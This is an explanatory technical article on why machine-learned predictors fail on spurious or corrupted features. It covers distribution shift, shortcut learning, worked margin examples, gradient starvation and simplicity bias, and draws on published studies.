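# Robustness of machine-learned predictors to spurious and corrupted features

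## What are spurious and corrupted features?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data, but does so less reliably, or not at all, once the model is in use. A corrupted feature is a property whose recorded value in use is missing, noisy, stuck, miscoded or manipulated, so that it no longer carries the information it carried in training. Either can make a model fail in use even if it did well in every test before release. The harm depends on the model's reliance on the feature, which is how much its output changes when someone changes or scrambles the feature's value. Researchers have mostly studied spurious and corrupted features separately, often using different terms for closely related problems.

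### Predictors, features and held-out tests

A predictor is a trained model that maps an input to a label or a number, such as a photograph to the name of an animal or a patient's record to a risk of death. The label is the outcome to be predicted. A feature is any measurable property of the input that the predictor can use. In a hospital database, the features are columns such as age or blood pressure. In a photograph, they are pixels, or patterns the model has learned to detect in them, such as a patch of green or the outline of a horn.

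Developers start from training data, which are examples whose labels they already know. In ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, they choose the model with the lowest average loss on those examples. The loss is a number that grows with the model's error. Deployment is the use of the finished model on new inputs.

Before deployment, developers usually set aside a random portion of their examples, train the model on the rest and score it on the portion they set aside. This held-out test can reveal memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples does badly on new ones, but it does not reveal reliance on a pattern that holds throughout the collection and fails elsewhere. Suppose that nine in ten cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and nine in ten camels stand on sand. A random split gives both parts the same proportions, so the rule "grass means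 cow" is right about 90% of the time in both training and the held-out test, even though it is wrong about every cow on sand. Developers can see that failure only if they know the background of each photograph and score each combination of label and background separately. The lowest of these scores is the worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature.

Sometimes a spurious feature matches the label in every example in the collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere,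 because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and adding more pictures of the same kind can't distinguish between them. A test where one of these features no longer matches the label can, but someone has to think of that feature first.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a similar gap in a practical problem. They trained a model to predict how often one search algorithm would beat another at minimising a mathematical function, using features computed from sampled values of the function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order does not affect how often each algorithm wins. The model's R² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no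 better than the average) was 0.85 on the original test functions but 0.23 on stretched versions of them.

### A changed link, a changed record, a deliberate change

Grass behind a cow is the standard example of a spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the link between "cow" and "green background" as strong but varying. The camera records the background accurately in a field and on a beach, but the background's relationship to the animal differs between the two. The cow's shape is a core feature, meaning that its link with the label should hold wherever the model is used.

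Vaccination records illustrate a corrupted feature. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, examined the records of a regional healthcare provider in the United States. Of 121,329 adults who had taken a COVID-19 test, only 40.5% were recorded as vaccinated, while public data indicated that between 75.7% and 90.3% of the region's adults had received at least one dose. Many people were probably vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider was not notified. If the tested patients were vaccinated at the same rate as the region's other adults, and nobody was wrongly recorded as vaccinated, then between 59% and 84% of the patients without a vaccination record had received a dose.

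Zhou and colleagues then imagine that the provider adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. Far more patients would be recorded as vaccinated, and a blank would be much more likely to mean "unvaccinated". Patients' health and the vaccine's effect would be unchanged, but a predictor trained on the old records would make errors on the new ones. A change in recording between training and use can hurt a predictor even when it makes the records more accurate.

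A feature can become corrupted when a sensor breaks down. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of a face recognition system whose camera loses a few pixels over the years. The system may know that a pixel's value is missing, or it may receive a random or constant value instead. A known gap is easier to handle because the system can at least try imputation, which means filling the gap with a substitute such as the feature's training average. If a dead pixel reads zero, it looks like a black pixel, so the system may not know that the value needs replacing.

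In spam filtering, a word such as "hurricane", which Globerson and Roweis mention as a strong sign of spam in one batch of mail, can lose its value because the topics of spam change. Spammers can also manipulate features deliberately. A spammer who knows that the filter penalises a word can drop it, misspell it, or pad the message with words from ordinary letters. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes such an adversary as one who warps the test data to get around what the classifier has learned. Unlike a broken sensor, which corrupts features regardless of their importance, a spammer has good reason to attack the features that the filter weights most.

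### Why the two faults look alike to a model

A feature with true value x is spurious if P(y | x), the probability of each label y among inputs with that value, differs between training and use, while the model receives the true x in both. A feature is corrupted if P(y | x) stays the same but the model in use receives c(x) instead of x, where c is whatever the recording process does to the value, such as adding noise or replacing it with zero.

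The idea of a hidden true value has a precedent in Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). Storkey supposes that the label depends on an underlying quantity, but the model receives only some function of that quantity, and the function can change between training and use. For instance, inflation changes what a sum of money is worth, and lighting changes how a colour appears.

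A fixed model's predictions depend only on the feature values it receives, so a weaker link between feature and label can affect accuracy in the same way as errors in recording the feature. Suppose a feature and a label each take two values, both labels are equally common, and the feature matches the label in 90% of training examples for each label. A model that predicts the matching label is right 90% of the time. If the link weakens in use, so that the true value matches the label only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 60%. If the link instead holds at 90% but a faulty recorder flips 37.5% of the values at random, the recorded value matches the label in 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6 of cases, and accuracy again falls to 60%. Both changes produce the same table of recorded values against labels, and therefore the same change in P(y | recorded value).

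People who look beyond that table can often tell a corrupted feature from a spurious one. A sensor stuck at zero stops varying, which an engineer can notice without any labels. If green backgrounds are as common as before but are no longer linked with cows, only labelled examples from the new setting will show the change. The repairs differ too. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) calls a change in the measuring system "measurement shift" and argues that restoring the original features is enough to resolve it, without learning new ones. Restoration would not make grass a good sign of a cow on a beach, because the link between them is missing even when the camera works correctly.

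Real predictors use many features at once, and Tanaka and colleagues give a definition of "spurious" that takes this into account. They split the input into a core part, z_core, and a spurious part, z_spurious. Given z_core, the label y depends on z_spurious in training but is independent of it in deployment. Predictors learn to use the spurious part because it adds information about the label in training, which reduces training error. The deployment condition makes the definition narrower than common usage. If a feature's correlation with the label reverses in deployment, the feature still carries information about the label, so it meets the condition only where the core part already determines the label.

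### The named kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the term "dataset shift", found that researchers used different names for it, such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and defined the same name in incompatible ways. They proposed classifying the main kinds by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes.

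| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y \| x) | A clinic sees older patients, with the same risk at each age |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x \| y) | An illness becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the link itself | P(x) | An office changes its rule for what counts as spam, while the mail stays the same |

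Their full definitions also depend on the direction of causation. They use "covariate shift" only when the inputs determine the label, and "label shift" only when the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. When the label produces the inputs, concept shift means that P(x | y) changes while P(y) does not.

Whether a spurious feature involves concept shift or covariate shift depends on how much of the input one considers. If x is only the green background, P(y | x) changes between the two collections, which is concept shift. If x is the whole photograph, P(y | x) stays the same, since a cow on a beach is a cow in either collection. Only the mix of photographs changes, which is covariate shift. A rule that recognises the animal is therefore right in both collections, and the model fails because it learned a different rule in training.

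Label shift also changes P(y | x), by Bayes' rule, without making any feature spurious. When a disease becomes rarer, a positive test result is more often a false alarm, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Storkey points out that the model is easy to correct if the new frequency of the disease is known, because only the old frequency needs to be replaced.

Corrupted features are harder to classify under this scheme. Zhou and colleagues proved that a change in the rate of missing values is covariate shift if the model receives a flag for each missing value, and if values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded features. The best predictor given both values and flags then stays the same. Without flags, the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and the best predictor for the old records is generally no longer the best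 for the new ones. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that manipulation can produce any kind of shift, because the adversary chooses what to alter.

### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

A spurious feature is a property of the data, and it does no harm until a model relies on it. A decision rule that relies on one is usually called a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training data but fails on held-out data. Of the rules that also work on held-out data, some keep working on systematically different data, as the designer intended, and the rest are shortcuts. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

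The phenomenon has an older nickname, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans often gave the right answer, but *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Another exhibition with the same trainer in view would not have revealed this, because it would have supplied the same cues, much as a held-out test set contains the same grass backgrounds as the training images.

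### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious if it arises by chance or because something else drives both, rather than because one causes the other. Most machine learning researchers use the term differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%), and a paper could give several reasons. Only 4% relied on a causal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, add a usage from security research, in which a shortcut is any feature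 that a small hostile change to the input can disrupt. They conclude that the field still has no unified formal definition.

A correlation can be spurious in the statistician's causal sense but not in the practical sense. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both. But the correlation is stable, so a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do quite well.

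More often, the two meanings apply to the same features, and Eisenstein (2022) explains why in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both go with praise in a set of restaurant reviews, as in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually does not change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the adjective affects the label. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein argues that a change of setting tends to alter a few parts of a complex system at a time, and that frequencies, such as how often people praise pizza, change more readily than the meanings of words. A feature that does not affect the label is therefore unlikely to predict it reliably in other settings, though it can, as the moonlight example shows.

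In the practical sense, a feature is spurious only relative to the setting where a predictor is used. Arjovsky and colleagues informally define a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Grass remains as good a sign of a cow as before if a program sorts new pictures from the same photo library, but not if people take a phone application to the beach. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely state which settings a correlation must hold in. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so requiring that would make all of them spurious. Even "natural" variation is ambiguous, since it could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can meaningfully define spuriousness or robustness without knowledge of the particular domain.

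## Why does one bad feature do so much damage?

The damage is easiest to calculate for a linear predictor, which multiplies each feature by a number called its weight and adds up the results to get a score. With labels +1 and −1, it predicts +1 if the score is above zero and −1 if it is below. Most neural networks that classify inputs also end in a linear predictor, applied to the features their earlier layers detect, so the arithmetic is relevant to them too.

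### How a feature's contribution sets the loss

Let x_j be the value of feature j, w_j its weight and y the label. The margin is y times the score, which is positive when the prediction is right. Feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the margin. If a fault sets the feature to zero, the margin falls by that amount. If a fault reverses the feature's sign, the margin falls by twice that amount, because the feature now subtracts what it used to add. Suppose an example has a margin of 3 and one feature contributes 2 of it. The prediction is still right if that feature is set to zero (the margin is 1) but wrong if its sign is reversed (the margin is −1).

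Globerson and Roweis build their analysis of deleted features on these contributions. They measure error with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1. An adversary who can delete K features from an example does the most harm by deleting those with the largest contributions. The margin then falls by the sum of those contributions. The loss rises by the same amount, unless the margin started above 1, in which case only the part of the fall below 1 adds to the loss. A feature's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so a rare word can have a large weight in a spam filter and affect only the few messages that contain it.

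### One strong feature and sixteen weak ones

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. Sixteen weak features each equal the label plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 4. Used alone, the strong feature predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, and a weak one does so 69.1% of the time.

If the strong feature has weight a and each weak feature has weight b, the margin is Gaussian with

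- mean: a + 16b
- variance: 0.25a² + 64b²

Accuracy is the probability that the margin is positive, which is Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to compare the group of examples in which a spurious feature agrees with the label to the group in which it disagrees.

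Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) study data of this kind in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*. Without corruption, the best predictor is linear, and when the features' noise is independent, it weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. That gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the strong feature and 1/4 = 0.25 for each weak one. The table compares these weights with using only the strong feature and with weighting all seventeen features equally.

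| Predictor | Strong feature intact | Set to zero | Given a random sign | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 50% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Best weights for the training data | 99.8% | 97.7% | 74.9% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 98.3% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 96.9% |

With the best training weights, the mean margin is 4 + 4 = 8 and the variance is also 4 + 4 = 8. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is 8/√8 = 2.83, so the accuracy is Φ(2.83) = 99.8%. Setting the strong feature to zero removes half of the mean and half of the variance, which lowers the ratio to 4/√4 = 2 and the accuracy to 97.7%. Reversing the feature makes the mean −4 + 4 = 0 without changing the variance, so the accuracy falls to 50%. A random sign leaves the feature intact half the time and reverses it the other half, so the accuracy is the average of 99.8% and 50%, or 74.9%.

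With equal weights, the strong feature contributes only 1 of the 17 units in the mean margin. The three ratios are 17/√64.25 = 2.12 when the strong feature is intact, 16/√64 = 2 when it is zero, and 15/√64.25 = 1.87 when it is reversed.

### The kind of failure matters as much as the weight

In this example, equal weights don't help when the strong feature is missing. Both predictors that use the weak features score 97.7% without it, because each is left with an equally weighted sum of the same sixteen features. Equal weights do help when the strong feature is reversed, raising the score by 47 percentage points.

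Setting the feature to zero is a mild failure here because zero is halfway between the two labels and is also the feature's training average, so it is the same as imputing the average. A sensor stuck at +1 does more harm. With the best training weights, the predictor would then classify almost all the +1 examples correctly but only half of the −1 examples, for an accuracy of 75%.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, list several other ways for a feature to fail, including added Gaussian noise. Extra noise leaves the mean margin alone but increases the variance by the square of the weight times the variance of the noise. If the strong feature picks up noise with variance 4, accuracy falls to 82.7% with the best training weights and to 98.0% with equal weights. A noisy strong feature is therefore worse than none for the predictor with the best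 training weights, which scored 97.7% without it.

In all these failures, the feature stays within roughly its usual range. Delgosha and colleagues consider an adversary who can set one feature to any value, and observe that every linear predictor then fails completely, because a large enough value outweighs everything else in the sum. Equal weights do not help. If the adversary sets the feature to −40 for every +1 example and +40 for every −1 example, accuracy with equal weights is about 0.1%. Their own nonlinear predictor multiplies each feature by its weight, then drops the largest and smallest products before adding the rest.

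### What hedging costs

Giving the strong feature less weight than the training data justify protects against its failure but lowers accuracy when nothing goes wrong. Equal weights score 98.3% on clean data against 99.8% for the best training weights, or about seven times as many errors. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often and in what way the strong feature fails.

Suppose the feature is reversed in a fraction q of cases and intact in the rest. Accuracy, in percent, is then 99.77 − 49.77q with the best training weights and 98.30 − 1.37q with equal weights. The two are equal at q = 0.030, so equal weights are more accurate when the feature is reversed in more than about 3% of cases.

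A compromise between the two does better at that point. If the strong feature's weight is 1.5 instead of 4 and the weak features keep 0.25 each, accuracy is 99.5% on clean data and 87.9% under reversal. With 3% of cases reversed, this compromise scores about 99.2%, while the other two score about 98.3%. Moderately reducing the strong feature's weight can therefore provide most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy on clean data, but choosing the weight requires knowing roughly how often the feature will fail. Training data that included failures would provide that information, but the training data in this example contain none.

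Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a more general form of the trade-off. Let A be the accuracy on clean inputs, Ã the accuracy on corrupted inputs and A* the share of predictions that stay the same under corruption. With two labels, a prediction on a corrupted input is right if it was right before and did not change, or if it was wrong before and did change. This leads to

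Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*), or equivalently A − Ã = (2A − 1)(1 − A*).

When a predictor is nearly always right on clean data, the accuracy it loses to corruption is close to the share of its predictions that the corruption changes. Raising A helps on corrupted data only if A* stays high. In the worked example, moving from equal weights to the best training weights raises A by 1.5 points, but it also raises the share of predictions that change under reversal from about 1.4% to 50%. If corruption changes more than half of the predictions, raising A while A* stays the same lowers accuracy on corrupted data. In the extreme case, the predictor uses only the strong feature, so reversal changes all its predictions and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3%.

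Liu's formula assumes that both labels are equally common in the examples and in the predictions, and that right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change. The last assumption is often false, because wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the threshold. Setting the strong feature to zero under the best training weights changes about 2% of the right predictions and about 39% of the wrong ones. But wrong predictions are so rare that the formula still gives 97.6%, close to the true 97.7%.

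Liu also traces the loss to particular features. If the loss is the negative of the margin, and corruption reverses some features and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss rises by twice what the reversed features contribute to the margin on average. This is the margin argument averaged over examples. With the best training weights, the strong feature contributes 4 on average, so reversing it cuts the average margin from 8 to 0.

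### Hedging needs redundancy

The sixteen weak features can replace the strong one because together they are as informative as it is. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, say their methods require such redundancy. If the other features carry little information about the label, taking weight off the strong one only makes the predictor worse.

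The weak features must also make different mistakes. In the worked example, their errors are independent and largely cancel in the sum. If the errors of any two weak features instead had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sum would be four times as large, and the sixteen together would give the right label only 84.1% of the time. Adding more features of the same kind could not raise this above 86.8%, because the shared part of the error does not average out.

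Hedging therefore becomes much less attractive. Equal weights now score 85.6% on clean data, which is worse than using the strong feature alone. The best training weights score 98.7%, but they put 64 times as much weight on the strong feature as on each weak one, up from 16 times before. Their score falls to 84.1% if the strong feature is set to zero and to 9.0% if it is reversed. Equal weights outperform the best training weights only if the strong feature is reversed in more than about 15% of cases.

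Features can also fail together. Dekel and colleagues describe a diagnostic system whose features are the results of medical tests. If a patient's blood sample is contaminated, every result from that sample becomes noise, while the other results are unaffected. Ten measurements of one sample therefore protect less well against contamination than ten measurements of separate samples would.

Spreading weight over many features helps only if they are unlikely to fail at once. One of Liu's examples, taken from earlier work on adversarial attacks, reverses the roles in the worked example. One feature matches the label with probability p > 1/2 and is never corrupted. Many weak features together predict the label more accurately, but corruption makes those of a +1 example look like those of a −1 example, and vice versa. A predictor that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate on clean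 data but less accurate on corrupted data. In the worked example, reversing all sixteen weak features would reduce the accuracy of equal weights to 3.1%, while the predictor that uses only the strong feature would still be 97.7% accurate.

With enough redundancy, the trade-off can disappear. Delgosha and colleagues consider d independent, equally informative features, where d is large, and an adversary who can alter a limited number of them in each example. If the adversary can alter fewer than roughly √d features, a predictor can neutralise the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Above that threshold, no predictor does better than guessing. If the information is spread less evenly, there may be no sharp threshold, and a robust predictor may have to discard many informative features and lose clean accuracy.

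In another example, one feature is more informative than each of the others, but its share of the total information vanishes as the number of features, d, grows. The number of alterations a predictor can withstand grows roughly as the cube root of d if it keeps this feature, and roughly as the square root of d if it discards it. These results hold in the limit of very many features and concern an adversary who sees each example and its label, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary sensor fault would justify discarding a good feature.

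### Weight undertraining

In the worked example, the strong feature's large weight is justified, and the weak features have enough weight for the model to rely on them when the strong one is missing. Training doesn't always give weak features that much weight. *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) uses "weight undertraining" for cases in which a few strong features prevent many weaker ones from getting much weight, even though the weaker ones together are just as informative.

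They demonstrated this with ten independent weak features and a label whose probability depended on their sum. They then added a strong feature equal to α times that sum plus a little noise. Unlike the strong feature in the worked example, this one only duplicates information the weak features already contain. For each value of α, they trained a logistic regression, a linear predictor that outputs probabilities, on 100 random data sets of 1,000 examples each and averaged the results. Removing the strong feature at test time made no difference when α was small, but accuracy fell sharply when α was large, even though the weak features still held all the information needed.

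The likely cause is the penalty on large weights that such training usually includes. Because the strong feature is nearly a copy of the sum, many ways of dividing the weight between it and the weak features produce almost the same scores. If the penalty is on the sum of squared weights, the division with the smallest penalty gives the strong feature 10α times the weight of each weak one. Each weak weight shrinks to about one eleventh at α = 1, and about one thousandth at α = 10, of its value in a predictor that gives the same scores without the strong feature. Shrinking them all equally would do no harm alone, since it would not change the sign of their sum. But weights estimated from 1,000 examples also contain random errors, which can be much larger than weights this small.

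Sutton and colleagues modelled their test on a self-driving system that Dean Pomerleau described in 1995. A neural network learned to steer along a dirt road with a ditch always on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. The edges of the road were faint but visible in both directions, but the network had not learned to steer by them because the ditch had been such a good guide.

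They also found signs of undertraining in two language tasks. To recognise names in news text, they trained one model on features based on word fragments and another on features based on lists of known names, with some basic features in both. Combining the two gave an F1 score, which balances missed names against false ones, of 86.61%, compared with 85.45% for a single model trained on all the features. For finding noun phrases, a similar combination raised the score from 94.34% to 94.77%. Combining the models amounts to averaging their weights, so ordinary training on all the features could have reached the same weights but did not. Averaging models can also reduce overfitting, though, so undertraining may not explain the whole gain.

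### Why sparse models are more exposed

A sparse predictor gives most features a weight of exactly zero, so if one of the few features it uses is corrupted, it has little or nothing else to predict from. Developers often encourage sparsity by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. Dekel and colleagues argue that this makes a predictor more vulnerable to corrupted features, and they prefer dense predictors that "hedge their bets across as many features as possible". They add that penalising squared weights does not guarantee that the weight is spread this way. If one feature happened to equal the label in the training data, training would probably still put most of the weight on it.

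A sparse predictor has the advantage that faults in the features it ignores do not affect it. Van der Maaten and colleagues argue that random losses are much more common in practice than worst-case ones, and a random loss will often hit an ignored feature. In the worked example, this advantage does not make up for having no other features to fall back on. If one of the seventeen features, chosen at random, is set to zero in each case, the predictor that uses only the strong feature scores 94.9%, and the best training weights score 99.6%. On clean data the gap is only two points, so a developer who wanted a short list of features might see little reason to keep the other sixteen.

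## Why does training favour a few strong or simple features?

Networks can neglect features that would have improved their predictions, and they can rely on a shortcut even when a core feature fits every training example. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of them based on how gradient descent works, that overlap and in places conflict.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent begins with small random weights. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a random batch of examples at each step. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for two labels equals log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 but only about 0.007 when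 the margin is 5, so an example has almost no further effect on training once the model classifies it correctly and confidently.

Suppose a linear model has two features that both match the label in every example. The strong one takes the values +3 and −3, the weak one +1 and −1, and both weights start at zero. Each step raises the strong feature's weight three times as much as the weak one's. Because its values are also three times as large, the strong feature contributes nine times as much to the margin. By the time the margin reaches 5, the strong feature supplies 4.5 of it and the weak one 0.5, and the gradient is a seventy-fifth of its initial size. Trained alone, the weak feature would also have reached a margin of 5, but in about ten times as many steps. If the strong feature's sign is later reversed, the margin becomes −4 and every prediction is wrong.

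Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that this process is a leading reason networks neglect useful features. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues define feature i as starving feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples they help to classify. The proof covers classification with two labels and two features, using very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to linear in their weights throughout training.

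They also show the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the points. The curve did not return with longer training, a penalty on large weights, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

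Their test on coloured digits is harder to interpret. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the recorded label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the set, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey versions. But a digit's shape matches the recorded label only 75% of the time, so colour predicted the training labels better, and the best predictor for the training data would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. Starvation may have played a part, but a network could fail this test without it.

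Starvation does no harm if the dominant feature still predicts well when the network is used, and Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it may even prevent overfitting in that case. They illustrate the harmful case with a borrowed example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so it can minimise its loss without learning chess.

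### Simplicity bias

A cleaner test needs a complex feature that predicts the label at least as well as the simple one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. In a "slab" feature, the two labels occupy alternating bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces and seven bands need six.

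Randomised accuracy shows which features a network uses. It is the network's accuracy on test examples after the value of one feature, or of a set of features, is replaced in each with the value from another example chosen at random. The replaced values look normal but no longer carry information about the label. If randomising feature S cuts accuracy to 50% and randomising everything else changes nothing, the network relies only on S.

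When the data contained one linear feature and many five-band slab features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy, the networks relied only on the linear feature. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in one test with 249 slab features. Randomising all the slabs barely changed the networks' scores, so the networks had not used the slabs to adjust their confidence either. The same networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear feature was absent. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the data and a network with one hidden layer, SGD makes the linear feature's weights larger than the slab feature's by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

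They repeated the test with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, relied entirely on the digit, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In both of these tests, ignoring the complex features did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band slab still gave 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomising the linear feature reduced them all to about 50%, and tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not help. The networks relied on the less predictive feature, which the statistics of the training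 data can't explain.

Two common ways of making models more robust did not solve the problem. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, still ignored the slabs because all its networks relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, increased margins somewhat by combining simple features where there were several, but the networks still ignored the complex ones. Shah and colleagues suspect that ensembles help in practice by pooling simple, noisy cues such as colour and texture.

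### How far the artificial data carry over

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. It is uncertain whether real spurious features are simpler than core ones, and whether networks trained on real images make so little use of the alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that models favour simple features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models relied almost exclusively on a misleading cue when it was simple, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark, and that their accuracy fell steeply on images where the cue was wrong. But researchers disagree about what "simple" should mean. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the average difference between classes first, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics.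 Other work finds that they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. *Position* warns that the real bias may be towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, which are often simple in both senses.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, examined the second step. They trained a small network on the 2,048 features that a pretrained image network computes, then looked for a few directions in the space of those features that determined the small network's output. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificially matched backgrounds, three directions were enough. Swapping everything outside those directions between images changed accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, while swapping the three directions cut it to 62.5%. On a two-class set of ordinary photographs, a single direction was enough to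 keep accuracy at 89.9%, compared with 93.1% originally. In each case, a second network trained on the remaining directions was also quite accurate, so the first had left useful information unused.

Morwani and colleagues show that small networks leave information unused on real data, but this doesn't mean the networks rely on a single recognisable cue, because one direction can combine many features. Every linear predictor with two labels depends on only one direction, including the equal-weight predictor that resisted a reversed feature so well in the earlier worked example.

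The joined-image result may also depend on how the networks are trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and photographs with a method that treats the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features. With this method, networks generally do use the photographs. Their complete failure to use them therefore comes from the usual training procedure, not from a limit on what networks can represent.

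### A proof for the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a detailed mathematical account of how a network comes to favour a shortcut. Each example has d inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third input is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The other inputs are random noise. Examples where the shortcut equals the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group.

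SGD trains both layers of the two-layer network on fresh examples with the cross-entropy loss. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight on the shortcut and an outgoing weight to the final score, and their signs are random at first. After a very short initial phase, the two weights in every unit have the same sign. Each later step enlarges the shortcut weight roughly in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially.

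The weights for the XOR rule also grow in proportion to their size during this phase, but they start much smaller. At each step, the shortcut's weights also get an extra increase about √d times larger than the XOR weights do, because the shortcut is a single input that correlates directly with the label, unlike the pair of inputs in the XOR rule. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction equals the shortcut on almost every example.

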